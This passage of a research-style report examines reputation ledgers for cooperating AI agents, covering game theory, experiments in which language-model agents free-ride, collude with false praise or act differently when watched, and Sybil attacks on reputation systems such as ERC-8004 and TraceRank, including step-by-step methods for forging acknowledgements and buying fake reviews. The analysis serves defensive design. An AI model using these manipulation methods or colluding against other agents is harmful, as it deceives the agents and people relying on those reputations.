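A reputation ledger can avoid the theorem's conclusion because it violates the first assumption. If C can look up the agent that is asking for help, it can refuse a defector and help everyone else. It then matters to each agent whether others think it is a defector. Sugaya and Wolitzky say that their result doesn't directly extend to players who see their partners' identities before they act. Very patient players who can see identities could rely on direct reciprocity, although that works poorly in large populations.

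Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, give a more general test for when bad types prevent cooperation. Cooperation fails in large populations if the bad types' action is "population dominant", meaning that anyone who takes it earns more than the population average by an amount proportional to the share of players who do something else. Defecting against everyone isn't population dominant when identities are visible, because the others can cooperate among themselves and refuse to cooperate with the defector. If players are patient and see all past actions, there is an equilibrium in which rational players cooperate with each other and defect against the bad types.

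Some kinds of help fail the test even when every record is perfect. Suppose each time A helps B, every other agent also gains X, as when A fixes a security flaw in software they all use. Participants can refuse to help a defector, but they can't stop it from benefiting from the repair. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that refusing everyone becomes population dominant if X is greater than (b − c)/2. With b = 5 and c = 1, a ledger can't sustain this kind of help in a large population if X is more than 2.

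Rewards don't necessarily solve this problem. In another of their examples, players can work for everyone's benefit and send money to those that do. Cooperation still fails, because a player that neither works nor pays earns more than average. Involuntary fines can make it succeed. So can a wealthy principal that pays only the agents that work, if everyone knows the principal is rational. For shared software, fines or a paying sponsor may therefore be more useful than a reputation ledger.

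The escape also depends on players keeping their identities, as they do in Sugaya and Wolitzky's model. If a defector can return under a new name, participants again have to distrust newcomers.

Letting agents see who their partners are makes cooperation possible, but some kinds of record may not support it. Heller and Mohlin find that a few committed agents also destroy Takahashi's equilibria based on indifference, except in boundary cases such as the donation game.

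### Agents that stay out without taking anything

Some agents that stay out of the ledger are abstainers rather than defectors. They neither give help nor ask for it, perhaps because their owners don't want to reveal their business or because the agents can do all the work themselves. Abstainers don't make participants worse off.

Suppose 40% of agents neither give help nor ask for it. With b = 5 and s = 0.5, the share of all agents that must participate falls from 25% to 15%. This is still 25% of the agents that ask for help, so one can leave abstainers out of the calculation. Low registration therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the ledger is failing. A ledger's success depends on how many unlisted agents ask for help and how often they get it.

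*Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) shows that abstainers can even help cooperation. Its model has no reputations. Players can contribute to a common pool, take a share without contributing, or stay out as "loners" and receive a small fixed income. The pool multiplies contributions by a factor r and divides the result among all participants, including those who gave nothing.

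The population can then move in a cycle. When most players contribute, defectors earn more and spread. Once defectors are common, the pool is nearly empty, so loners do better. As more players stay out, groups shrink. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, a guide to simulations of the model, explains that contributing becomes worthwhile again when the typical group has fewer than r members. For example, if r = 3 and two players join, each gets back 1.5 for every 1 it contributes. Contributors then spread, groups grow and defection becomes tempting again.

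If r is 2 or less, lasting cycles don't occur, and the population always returns to a state in which everyone is a loner. The smallest possible group has two members, and when r is below 2, even they are tempted not to contribute. If r is above 2, the three strategies can keep cycling indefinitely. According to EvoLudo, experiments with people later confirmed the oscillations.

However, *Replicator dynamics for optional public good games* (2002) finds that each strategy's average payoff over these cycles equals that of the loners. Being able to leave prevents defectors from taking over permanently, but cooperators don't keep the gains from cooperation.

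A ledger for one-to-one favours can't rely on this mechanism. Refusing a favour saves c however few agents remain, so helping strangers never becomes worthwhile without a reputation. But a ledger above its participation threshold can do better than the cycles, because participants keep the gains from helping each other.

Participants can leave unlisted agents alone until those agents ask for help, then ask them to register, give help first or pay. Unlike compulsory registration, this doesn't penalize agents for staying out of the ledger.

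## Do AI agents cooperate more when they can see each other's records?

Game theory can show when helping is worthwhile, but AI agents may not work this out or act on it. In most experiments, agents cooperated more when they had records of each other's behavior. The increase ranged from almost nothing to more than 80 percentage points.

### Learning agents that ignored reputations

*Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) simulated ten agents under conditions that should have favored cooperation. Randomly paired agents played the two-sided donation game, and each could see its partner's reputation, either 1 or 0. A central system assigned these reputations by stern judging, with an error rate of one in a thousand.

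The agents started without a strategy and learned by trial and error, using a standard method called Q-learning. Each agent kept a table of the payoff it expected from cooperating and from defecting with each kind of partner. It usually chose the action with the higher expected payoff, but 10% of the time it chose at random to explore. It then updated the table based on the results.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the agents cooperated barely more than under a rule that gave everyone a bad reputation. Even with b = 10, cooperation reached only 40%. Models in which agents copy successful strategies predict about 70% cooperation at b = 5 in a population of this size.

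Anastassacos and colleagues explain that universal defection remains an equilibrium even under stern judging. At first, the agents behave so erratically that a good reputation brings little extra help, while each defection raises an agent's own payoff by 1. The agents therefore learn to defect, and soon none of them rewards a good reputation.

One remedy was to add agents with a fixed strategy, which always cooperated with partners whose reputation was 1 and defected against the rest. When these made up 20% of the population, the other agents reliably learned to cooperate. They also learned to discriminate by reputation, because stern judging penalizes agents that help everyone. The same percentage was enough in populations of other sizes.

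The incentive condition suggests why 20% fixed agents was enough, since c/b is also 20% in this game. With two fixed agents among the ten, a learner meets one of them in 22% of rounds. A good reputation is then worth about 1.10 in the next round, slightly more than the 1 the learner gives up to earn it, even if all the other learners ignore reputations. With only one fixed agent, a good reputation would be worth 0.55.

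Anastassacos and colleagues also tried rewarding each agent partly for how well its strategy would do against itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75%, because the agents didn't always agree on what the reputations meant. Some learned to cooperate with partners labelled 1 and others with partners labelled 0. Under stern judging, either convention works only if everyone adopts it. Fixed agents solve this problem by giving the learners a convention to copy. When Anastassacos and colleagues combined fixed agents with the self-play reward, 5% fixed agents were enough for at least 90% cooperation.

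Cooperation was much harder when the agents also had to learn how to assign reputations. After each encounter, a randomly chosen agent judged both players but earned nothing for it. Even when half the population was fixed, the learners cooperated with each other only 30% of the time. Adding the second remedy raised this to 80%. In 75% of cases, the learners then settled on image scoring, which gives self-interested agents no reason to refuse defectors. Image scoring may have worked here because the fixed half of the population refused defectors regardless of incentives.

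Chiva Gil's learners also needed a critical mass of agents that discriminated. An operator could supply some of these by running agents that always follow the default norm. Anastassacos and colleagues note that this may require few resources when the agents are software.

### Language models that read each other's histories

Language models can work out the value of a reputation from a description of the game, without trial and error. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The prompts told each agent to maximize its own points and called the actions "A0" and "A1" to avoid hinting at the right choice.

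The agents played four games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** an agent gives up 1 by cooperating, and its partner gains 2.
- **Public goods game:** this is the three-player game that Wei and colleagues studied, with contributions multiplied by 1.5.
- **Traveler's dilemma:** two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. If they match, both receive that number.
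- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to entrust more money to a trustee, and the trustee decides whether to share the returns.

In the reputation versions, agents met new partners at random in each round. With basic records, they saw what their partners had done in the last three rounds. With extended records, they also saw the recent histories of their partners' earlier partners, and so on. Tewolde and colleagues told agents in the prompt that there was an 80% chance of another round after each one, but ran 15 rounds and gave later ones less weight.

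The payoffs were rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The average score was 0.072 without any mechanism, 0.321 with basic records and 0.227 with extended records. It was 0.587 when agents played the same partners throughout. The table gives the results for each game on the same scale, as percentages.

| Game | No mechanism | Basic records | Extended records | Same partners throughout |
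|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 10% | 41% | 36% | 77% |
| Public goods game | 3% | 17% | 10% | 33% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 6% | 4% | 2% | 36% |
| Trust game | 9% | 67% | 43% | 89% |

Records therefore helped in three of the four games. However, the trust game's scores overstate cooperation because they don't show whether trustees shared the returns. The two players earn 20 in total whenever the investor entrusts the money, even if the trustee keeps it all. Each score also combines only three runs of each setup, so small differences between results may be due to chance.

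Two other mechanisms did better than reputation or repetition. One, mediation, scored 0.695. It lets agents have a third party choose for them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of the one that delegated if only one does. If agent B delegates, agent A gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by acting alone.

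Contracts scored 0.801. For example, agents could agree that any agent that defects pays its partner 2. Defecting against a cooperator then brings 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 2 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. Mediation needs someone who can act for the agents, and contracts need someone who can enforce payments, whereas a ledger only has to provide information.

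### Does selection make reputation more effective?

Tewolde and colleagues report that the mechanisms become more effective under evolutionary selection, but they didn't test this for reputation. They simulated a population that started with equal shares of the six models, and models that earned more became more common. Scores rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts.

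The simulation requires data on what each combination of models earns when they play each other. With reputation, these earnings also depend on the records the agents have built up with everyone else. If the mix of models changed, the records would change too, so the original results could no longer predict each model's earnings. Selection might strengthen reputation as well, but it could also favor agents that exploit others without being punished.

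Vallinder and Hughes combined reputation with selection in their 2024 study of the donor game, a version of the donation game in which donors choose how much to give. Successful agents passed on their strategies to later generations. Populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up earning far more than those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. Tewolde and colleagues point out that each model played only against itself and that agents saw information only from the previous round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* adds that the game had a fixed end, so cooperation wasn't an equilibrium. The results may therefore reflect how generous each model tends to be, as well as how well it responds to the value of a good reputation.

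### Why the histories helped so little

In CoopEval, a good record brought an agent few benefits. The models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history. This comparison partly reflects timing, because agents lacked a history only in the first round.

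The payoffs made this especially damaging. The Prisoner's Dilemma had b = 2 and an 80% chance of another round. If partners look only at an agent's last action, cooperating raises the agent's total payoff only if it makes the next partner at least 1/(0.8 × 2) = 63 percentage points more likely to cooperate. If partners respond to a defection in all three rounds in which it remains visible, a difference of about 26 points in each round is enough. When partners change, many strangers must respond to an agent's behavior, rather than one long-term partner.

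In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, models other than Gemini also chose to free-ride or undercut their partners in 50–100% of first rounds, so later partners saw mostly bad records. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that a few uncooperative agents may be enough to undermine cooperation for everyone. They also note that free-riding may seem easier to get away with when partners keep changing.

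Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the reasons the models gave for their decisions. In the reputation condition, 58% of explanations included uncertainty about other players' intentions, and none included reciprocity. Reciprocity appeared occasionally when agents kept the same partners. The explanations may not fully reflect how the models decided, but they are consistent with the models' failure to reward cooperation.

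Extended records lowered the average score, although in theory they should have helped by letting agents distinguish a justified defection from an unjustified one. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models struggled with long histories or with the way the prompts presented them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, showing two rounds instead of three raised the score from 41% to 49% with basic records and from 36% to 54% with extended ones.

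The models cooperated more when another round was less likely, even though a lower chance should weaken the incentive to cooperate. With basic records, the Prisoner's Dilemma score was 54% when the chance of another round was 70%, but 32% when it was 90%. The way Tewolde and colleagues averaged the scores may explain part of this difference. The first three rounds count for about two-thirds of the total at 70%, but only about a third at 90%. If agents cooperate less in later rounds, the 70% condition will have a higher score even if they behave identically in both.

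### Agents that gossip about each other

Records had a much larger effect in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, which tested a system called ALIGN. After each exchange in the donation game, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, ranging from praise to criticism. Later donors can read these messages before deciding whether to help. No two agents meet twice, which rules out direct reciprocity.

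With b = 5 and c = 1, the agents helped in the following percentages of exchanges:

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

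The average cooperation rate across the eight models rose from about 5% to 86%. Gossip also raised payoffs in an investment game and in a simulated market where sellers chose the quality of their products. Results for some models varied a lot between the five runs, with standard errors above 20 percentage points for Gemini and Qwen.

The reasoning models appear to have cooperated because it was in their interest. When the game had a known final round, they mostly refused to help even with gossip, as game theory predicts, while some of the chat models kept helping. In games without a known end, cooperation generally increased as agents gave more weight to future payoffs, especially among the reasoning models.

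Each agent in the donation game had only four chances to help, which is too few to show whether agents would stop helping once they had earned a good reputation. With long-lived agents, this is the main danger of a ledger that records only help. The danger is smaller in ALIGN because recipients can also report refusals.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also tested ALIGN against agents that tried to exploit it. In one test, an agent always refused to help and never posted messages. The others helped it less and less as they met it and read about its refusals. In another test, two attackers refused to help anyone, praised each other and posted false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers. They compared the messages with their own experience and learned to discount the false ones.

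Cooperation also depended on the form of the messages. When recipients could post only a 1 or a 0, cooperation fell sharply unless the prompts explained which number was positive. The learning agents had the same problem when they disagreed about what the labels meant. Even with the explanation, several models cooperated less than they did with written messages.

### Agents that choose their partners

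In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) found a similarly large effect with a system called RepuNet. They ran 20 agents on GPT-4o mini, some with prosocial preferences and others with selfish ones. After each encounter, an agent describes its partner's reputation in words, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to stay connected. The agent also rates its own reputation and can gossip about its partner to others.

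The agents faced three situations: a Prisoner's Dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving program, and an investment game in which a trustee could break its promise to share the returns. The table gives the average cooperation rate over the last five rounds, along with the results when Ren and colleagues removed parts of the system.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy program | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
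| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These results support a shared ledger less than they first seem to. A ledger is meant to help agents that have never met, but most of the improvement came from agents keeping track of their own partners and dropping the bad ones. Without gossip, agents formed reputations only from their own encounters, and cooperation was just two to four percentage points lower than with the full system.

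In snapshots from individual runs, cooperative agents formed dense clusters and cut their connections to agents with low reputations. A defector could lose all future exchanges, which gives agents another reason to protect their reputations. In the energy program, about 90% of the gossip was positive. This is some evidence that language models may be reluctant to report bad behavior, even when they have no obvious reason to fear retaliation.

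### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in ways that affect how useful a record is. The table compares them on the games most similar to the two-sided donation game.

| | Anastassacos and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues | *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Q-learners | Six language models | Eight language models | GPT-4o mini |
| What they see | A label, 1 or 0 | Recent actions | Written judgments | Their own ratings and gossip |
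| Choose partners? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cooperation without records | Very low | 10% | 5% on average | 9% |
| Cooperation with records | Almost unchanged | 36–41% | 86% on average | 93% |

The payoffs explain part of the difference. ALIGN's agents played with b = 5 and valued the next round at 99% of the current one. Cooperating was worthwhile for them if it made the next donor at least about 20 percentage points more likely to help, compared with 63 points in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma. But the payoffs can't explain all of it, because the Q-learners also played with b = 5 and still learned to defect.

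A more general reason is that agents need to agree on how to read a record. In ALIGN, agents' messages include whether the writer approved of what the donor did, so readers don't have to work this out. CoopEval gave agents a list of actions and let each one draw its own conclusions, so they could disagree about which defections were justified. CoopEval leaves reputation systems with explicit norms to future work.

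This suggests that a ledger should come with an assessment rule and a default norm instead of leaving each agent to interpret the entries, especially because language models can be too forgiving when they judge refusals in groups.

Prompts also matter. CoopEval told agents that future partners would see their actions, but didn't suggest how to use the records. ALIGN prompted agents to reflect on how to achieve their goals in the long run. In an ablation, remembering these reflections helped some weaker models but wasn't the main cause of cooperation. RepuNet also asked agents to consider how others saw them.

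*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and found that reasoning models tended to focus on immediate payoffs in repeated games. Several of them reciprocated more after a brief reminder to maximize the total payoff across all rounds. Operators could therefore make a ledger more effective by reminding their agents that today's decision affects later ones, without asking them to be altruistic.

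Results for one model may not apply to another. GPT-4o mini, which Ren and colleagues used for their main results, was the most cooperative model in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* even without gossip. In CoopEval, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games without any mechanism, while the newer models nearly always defected. A model that does well under one mechanism may also do poorly under another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning had the highest average payoff under repetition and contracts, but the lowest under both forms of reputation.

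It is hard to tell how much each difference between the experiments matters because there are so many. A clearer test would run CoopEval's games with the same models and payoffs but add a standing label and a rule for using it. If cooperation rose to ALIGN's level, the lack of a shared norm would be the likely cause of CoopEval's low scores.

### Did any experiment include agents that stayed out?

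None of these experiments included agents that both defected and refused to take part in the reputation system. In CoopEval, every agent's actions automatically became part of its history. The Q-learners could ignore other agents' reputations, but they couldn't avoid having one. The fixed agents made cooperation easier because they all followed the norm. In RepuNet, Ren and colleagues either gave every agent a reputation or removed reputations for all of them.

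The silent defector in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* comes closest to an agent that refuses to take part. It didn't join the gossip, but others could identify it and report its refusals, so the experiment tested whether agents can exclude a known defector, not how they treat one that isn't listed. A defector that could change its name after every exchange would have been a much harder test.

Jung and colleagues designed a test that could help predict how agents would behave outside a ledger. They tell a model either that its choice will be public and affect its reputation score, or that it will be anonymous and unrecorded. The difference in cooperation shows how much the model's behavior depends on being observed. Separately, they vary the partner's reputation to see whether the model treats strangers with good and bad scores differently. A model could cooperate more when its own reputation is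 at stake but ignore everyone else's, in which case it would do little to enforce the norm of cooperation.

Jung and colleagues also create societies of five that mix unprompted agents with agents they instruct to keep cooperating. But the agents are anonymous, so they can't use reputations to decide whom to help.

The experiments therefore can't show how many agents must participate before others would do better by joining. That number depends on how often participants help unlisted agents. In CoopEval, models cooperated more with partners that had no history than with partners that had just cooperated. If participants treated unlisted agents this generously throughout, agents would do better by staying out, no matter how many others joined.

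## Can false acknowledgements buy a good reputation?

The signature on an acknowledgement proves that the holder of the recipient's key wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since, but not that any help took place. If one owner controls both A and B, B can thank A for work that A never did.

Agents that would otherwise help have a reason to forge acknowledgements instead. In the example with b = 5, c = 1 and 40% participation, an acknowledgement brings A later help worth 1.44 on average. Recipients forget to sign 10% of the time, so helping brings A an average of 1.30. A's second identity always signs, so forging brings the full 1.44. After costs, A gains 0.30 by helping and almost 1.44 by forging. A self-interested agent therefore does better to forge, as long as forging costs less than helping and nobody detects it. A defence must make forgery cost more than helping, but it needn't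 make forgery impossible.

### Ten identities that praise each other

Suppose an attacker registers ten identities, and each one signs an acknowledgement for each of the other nine. Every identity then has nine valid acknowledgements. If participants help any agent that has at least five, all ten are in good standing, although none of them has ever helped anyone. With a hundred identities, each would have 99 acknowledgements.

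EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina proposed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, gives praise more weight if it comes from agents that are themselves trusted. It begins with a small set of agents that everyone trusts in advance. Applied to acknowledgements, it works as follows:

1. Each agent divides its trust among the agents it has acknowledged, in proportion to how often it acknowledged them.
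2. An agent's score depends on the trust it receives, and trust from an agent with a high score counts for more.
3. A fixed share of all trust, say 20%, always goes to the starting set.
4. The calculation repeats until the scores stop changing.

An agent outside the starting set therefore has a score of 0.8 times the trust it receives. The attacker's ten identities receive trust only from each other, so their combined score must equal 80% of itself, which is possible only if the score is zero. Adding more identities doesn't change that.

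However, false praise can multiply a small amount of real trust. Suppose one of the ten identities, X, helps an honest agent whose score is 0.05 and receives a tenth of that agent's trust. X's score becomes 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004. If X and a second identity then give all their trust to each other, X's score rises to about 0.011, because the trust keeps returning to it. The other eight identities can't raise X's score any further.

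An honest newcomer also starts at zero under EigenTrust and has to help an already trusted agent to gain reputation. Somebody must choose the starting set of trusted agents, and agents with different principals may not agree on it.

### Can any score resist this?

A score that needed no starting set would avoid that disagreement. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* calls a score symmetric if an agent's reputation depends only on the pattern of links between agents. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful symmetric score can resist Sybil attacks.

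An attacker can copy the whole pattern of acknowledgements by creating one fake identity for each agent in the ledger and having the fakes sign the same acknowledgements among themselves as the real agents did. The copy of the most respected agent then has the same position among the fakes as the original has among the real agents, so a symmetric score must be the same for both.

Scores can instead depend on who is asking. C might start with the agents that have helped it, then extend some trust to the agents that have helped them. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman says a Sybil-proof system needs full personalisation of this kind.

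It isn't a sufficient condition. Seuken and Parkes (2014), in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*, study agents that work for each other in private, so nobody else can check what they report. The agents have no earlier relationships, and new identities cost almost nothing. One scoring method, called Drop-Edge, ignores all reports from agents that are currently asking for help. This removes any reason for an agent to lie about its own work, but an attacker can use a second identity as its witness:

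1. Agent K does 10 units of work for C and receives 10 units in return, so neither owes the other anything.
2. K creates three identities and falsely reports that each of them did 10 units of work for K.
3. The three identities ask C for help. K isn't asking, so the method accepts its report.
4. Each identity now has a score of 10, because C trusts K and K has vouched for it. When C helps one of them, the other two keep their scores.

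K could have created 300 identities just as easily. Seuken and Parkes prove that whenever an agent that has done enough work can vouch for any number of others, an attacker can profit greatly from fake identities (Sybils). A weaker form of vouching can prevent the most profitable attacks, but under the model's assumptions some smaller attack always remains worthwhile.

Other designs also reduce the attacker's gain without removing it. *MeritRank* (2022) finds three personalised scores vulnerable to Sybils, though others had considered them resistant. Letting trust fade with distance makes one of these scores somewhat more resistant but less accurate. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (2014) limits the damage each dishonest user can do, but the limit is too loose to discourage an attacker from creating more such users.

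### Who writes the feedback in ERC-8004?

ERC-8004, whose contracts have been live since January 2026, leaves whoever reads the feedback to deal with Sybils. The standard defines an identity registry, a reputation registry for feedback from clients, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. People from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google wrote the standard, according to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*.

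A feedback record contains a number and, optionally, two labels and a link to a file with evidence such as proof of payment. Anyone can review an agent except its owner and operators, but an owner can get round this rule by opening another wallet. Each agent's identity is a token that its owner can transfer. Feedback is attached to the agent's identity number, so someone who buys the token also gets the reputation.

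Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every identity and feedback entry on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 feedback records. The validation registry was not yet running on any of the three.

To find possible Sybils, Xiong and colleagues looked up which address first sent each reviewer's wallet the currency it needed to pay transaction fees. They then traced that address's own first funder, and so on. If several reviewers led back to the same source, they flagged them all.

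| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that flagged reviewers wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Feedback with no proof of payment or link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
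| Median cost of writing one record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Ethereum had the smallest share of flagged feedback, but much of it concerned the agents that clients were most likely to hire. Of the rated agents there with a valid registration file and a listed service, 81% had received at least one flagged review. Among those that also had other feedback, flagged reviews had raised scores by a median of 15.9 points. On BNB Smart Chain, flagged reviews had lowered the scores of agents that also had other feedback by a median of 9.1 points, which means many of those reviews were not simple praise.

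### How certain are the Sybil figures?

A shared funder suggests that reviewers are connected, but it doesn't prove that they are one person or that their reviews are false. A cryptocurrency exchange might be the first to fund the wallets of many unrelated customers, and a company might run several honest reviewing agents. Xiong and colleagues ignored funding from smart contracts because these often serve many users. They give no error rate for their method, which can also miss an attacker who funds each wallet from a different source.

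The reviewers' behavior is evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with the same funder wrote 21,863 records, about 74% of the total, and gave a score of 70 in 73% of them. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 then made no further transactions. About 41% of the rated agents on Base didn't link to a registration file, so it is unclear how most clients could have found and used them.

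Coordinated feedback can still be honest. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, found that one address wrote 65.8% of the feedback on the first 10,000 agents, but did not treat such patterns as proof of malice. Common labels in that dataset include "liveness" and "reachability", which a monitoring service could check automatically for hundreds of agents. The percentages in the table are therefore better evidence that reviewers aren't independent than that they are lying, but in either case their reviews aren't separate opinions.

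The reviews lack supporting evidence regardless of the Sybil method. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the kind of payment that agents normally use to buy services, let alone paid the agent they reviewed. Some may have used a free service, but the registry offers no way to tell.

False feedback is also cheap. In the example where helping B costs A a dollar of computing time, A could write about 370 records on Base for that dollar. Agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of a record. They did not test whether false feedback had diverted any of this money.

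An attacker can damage a rival's reputation just as cheaply. The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, and the contract accepts almost any number as a rating. The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and one more record of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. ERC-8004's specification warns against averaging feedback from unselected reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that the outside services meant to judge reviewers did not exist yet.

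### Requiring proof of an exchange

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every record refer to an interaction that others can verify, such as a completed payment or a confirmed task. This would stop reviewers from rating agents they had never dealt with. An honest newcomer that already has paying customers could meet this requirement with little extra effort.

However, an attacker can pay itself by moving money between its own wallets. It loses only the transaction fee, which averages 1.7 cents according to *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 records that already included a claimed proof of payment. The registry doesn't verify these claims, but even a verified payment wouldn't show that the buyer and seller had different owners.

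Proof of payment is even less useful for unpaid favours. Signed requests and automatic checks could replace it for some tasks, but one owner could still have two identities do worthless tasks for each other. A program can confirm that A ran B's tests, but not whether anybody needed them.

Reviewers could also put down a deposit and lose it if someone successfully disputes their feedback. Xiong and colleagues suggest this as one way to make influence more expensive. The deposit would deter an attacker only if others were likely to notice the false feedback and could prove it false. It might also prevent an honest newcomer with little money from leaving feedback.

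### Limiting the effect of each review

A median or trimmed average prevents one extreme number from deciding an agent's score. An attacker must write about half of the records to control a median. Xiong and colleagues also recommend limiting each reviewer's weight, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times.

These measures work well for agents with many independent reviews, but most agents have few. The average rated agent on Base had 4.3 records, so an attacker could outvote them with five false records for a total of 1.4 cents. Newcomers are the most vulnerable, because two false complaints outweigh a single honest review. Requiring a minimum number of reviews would protect them from early false complaints, but they would have to wait longer for a usable score. A limit on each reviewer also doesn't restrain an attacker that can create more reviewers.

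The limit could apply to each group of wallets with a common funder. An attacker would then need many separate sources of money, which a wealthy attacker could arrange without much difficulty, given some planning. Honest reviewers that funded their wallets through the same exchange would have to share one vote.

### Relying on an honest majority

*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) tested a more careful way of combining ratings. In its system, Cairn, agents look up a tool, data source or other agent before using it, and rate it from 0 to 1 afterwards. Ratings lose half their weight every three days. Scores based on little evidence stay close to 0.5, so a single rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to 0.46.

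In simulations, Cairn dealt well with attackers as long as they were a minority. Some attackers worked properly only for members of their own group and gave each other perfect ratings. Others gave every agent a zero. Cairn largely failed to detect the colluding group once it was no longer a minority. When about half the raters gave every agent a zero, Cairn wrongly condemned nearly all the honest agents.

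One controller can create a majority by registering enough identities. Chard and colleagues acknowledge that such Sybil attacks remain a fundamental threat, but none of the six kinds of agent they simulated could create new identities. If all the reviewers flagged in the ERC-8004 study were dishonest, honest reviewers would already be a minority on all three blockchains.

By Cairn's formula, about 22 fresh perfect ratings raise a new agent's score above 0.9. Because ratings fade, an attacker would need about five more each day to keep it there. This makes a false reputation harder to maintain, but honest agents have to maintain theirs too. Cairn recommends an agent only if its faded ratings together carry at least as much weight as about 1.3 new ones from direct use. An agent that received ten ratings today and none afterwards would drop out of the recommendations in about nine days, even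 if all ten were perfect.

A patient attacker can also behave well until it has a good score. Within the simulated period, Cairn detected 95% of the agents that did this, but only after they had begun to give wrong answers. Other agents then mostly avoided them, the bad ratings faded, and the attackers received new requests until Cairn detected them again.

How agents used the scores mattered as much as how Cairn calculated them. Chard and colleagues measured detection with a measure called F1, which is 1 if a system catches every liar and accuses nobody else. F1 was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured partners with high scores. It fell to 0.07 when they used only partners above a fixed threshold, because agents didn't deal with suspected liars and so produced no new evidence about them. The threshold still kept most requests away from those suspects, so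 the low F1 doesn't mean that liars fooled everyone. But a strictly applied threshold would exclude every newcomer.

This problem should be less severe with a reputation ledger, because participants that refuse to help D can still ask D for help, and D's response gives them new evidence.

### Counting only payments from trusted buyers

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose using payments instead of reviews. Their method, TraceRank, ranks services that agents buy through x402, a protocol for small automatic payments over the web. TraceRank gives some addresses a starting score based on outside evidence, such as successful trading or a reputation on social media. Each payment then counts as an endorsement, weighted by the buyer's score, the amount paid and how recently the payment was made.

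Shi and Joo illustrate this with a spam service that attracts 10,000 new wallets and a background-check service with 50 experienced customers. The spam service receives more payments, and their total value is higher, but TraceRank ranks it lower because its customers have almost no reputation. Shi and Joo report no measurements of how well the method works.

The published formula has weaknesses that the example doesn't reveal. Apart from any starting score of its own, a service's score is the weighted average of its buyers' scores, multiplied by a factor α between 0 and 1. If α = 0.85 and a service's only customer has a score of 1, the service scores 0.85. If nine more customers, all without a reputation, each pay the service as much as the first did, its score falls to 0.085. Honest newcomers would therefore lower the score of every service they bought from, and an attacker could lower a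 rival's score by becoming its customer.

An attacker can also spread one good score across many identities. If it persuades a single trusted buyer to pay one of its services, that service scores 0.85. The service can then pay a cent to each of nine others, and all nine score 0.72. EigenTrust would divide the trust among the nine, but TraceRank gives each of them the full amount.

An attacker could also exploit the starting scores. Shi and Joo suggest that these could draw on ERC-8004 feedback, in which case an attacker could buy its first score for less than a cent.

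### Tracing payments from the buyer's own suppliers

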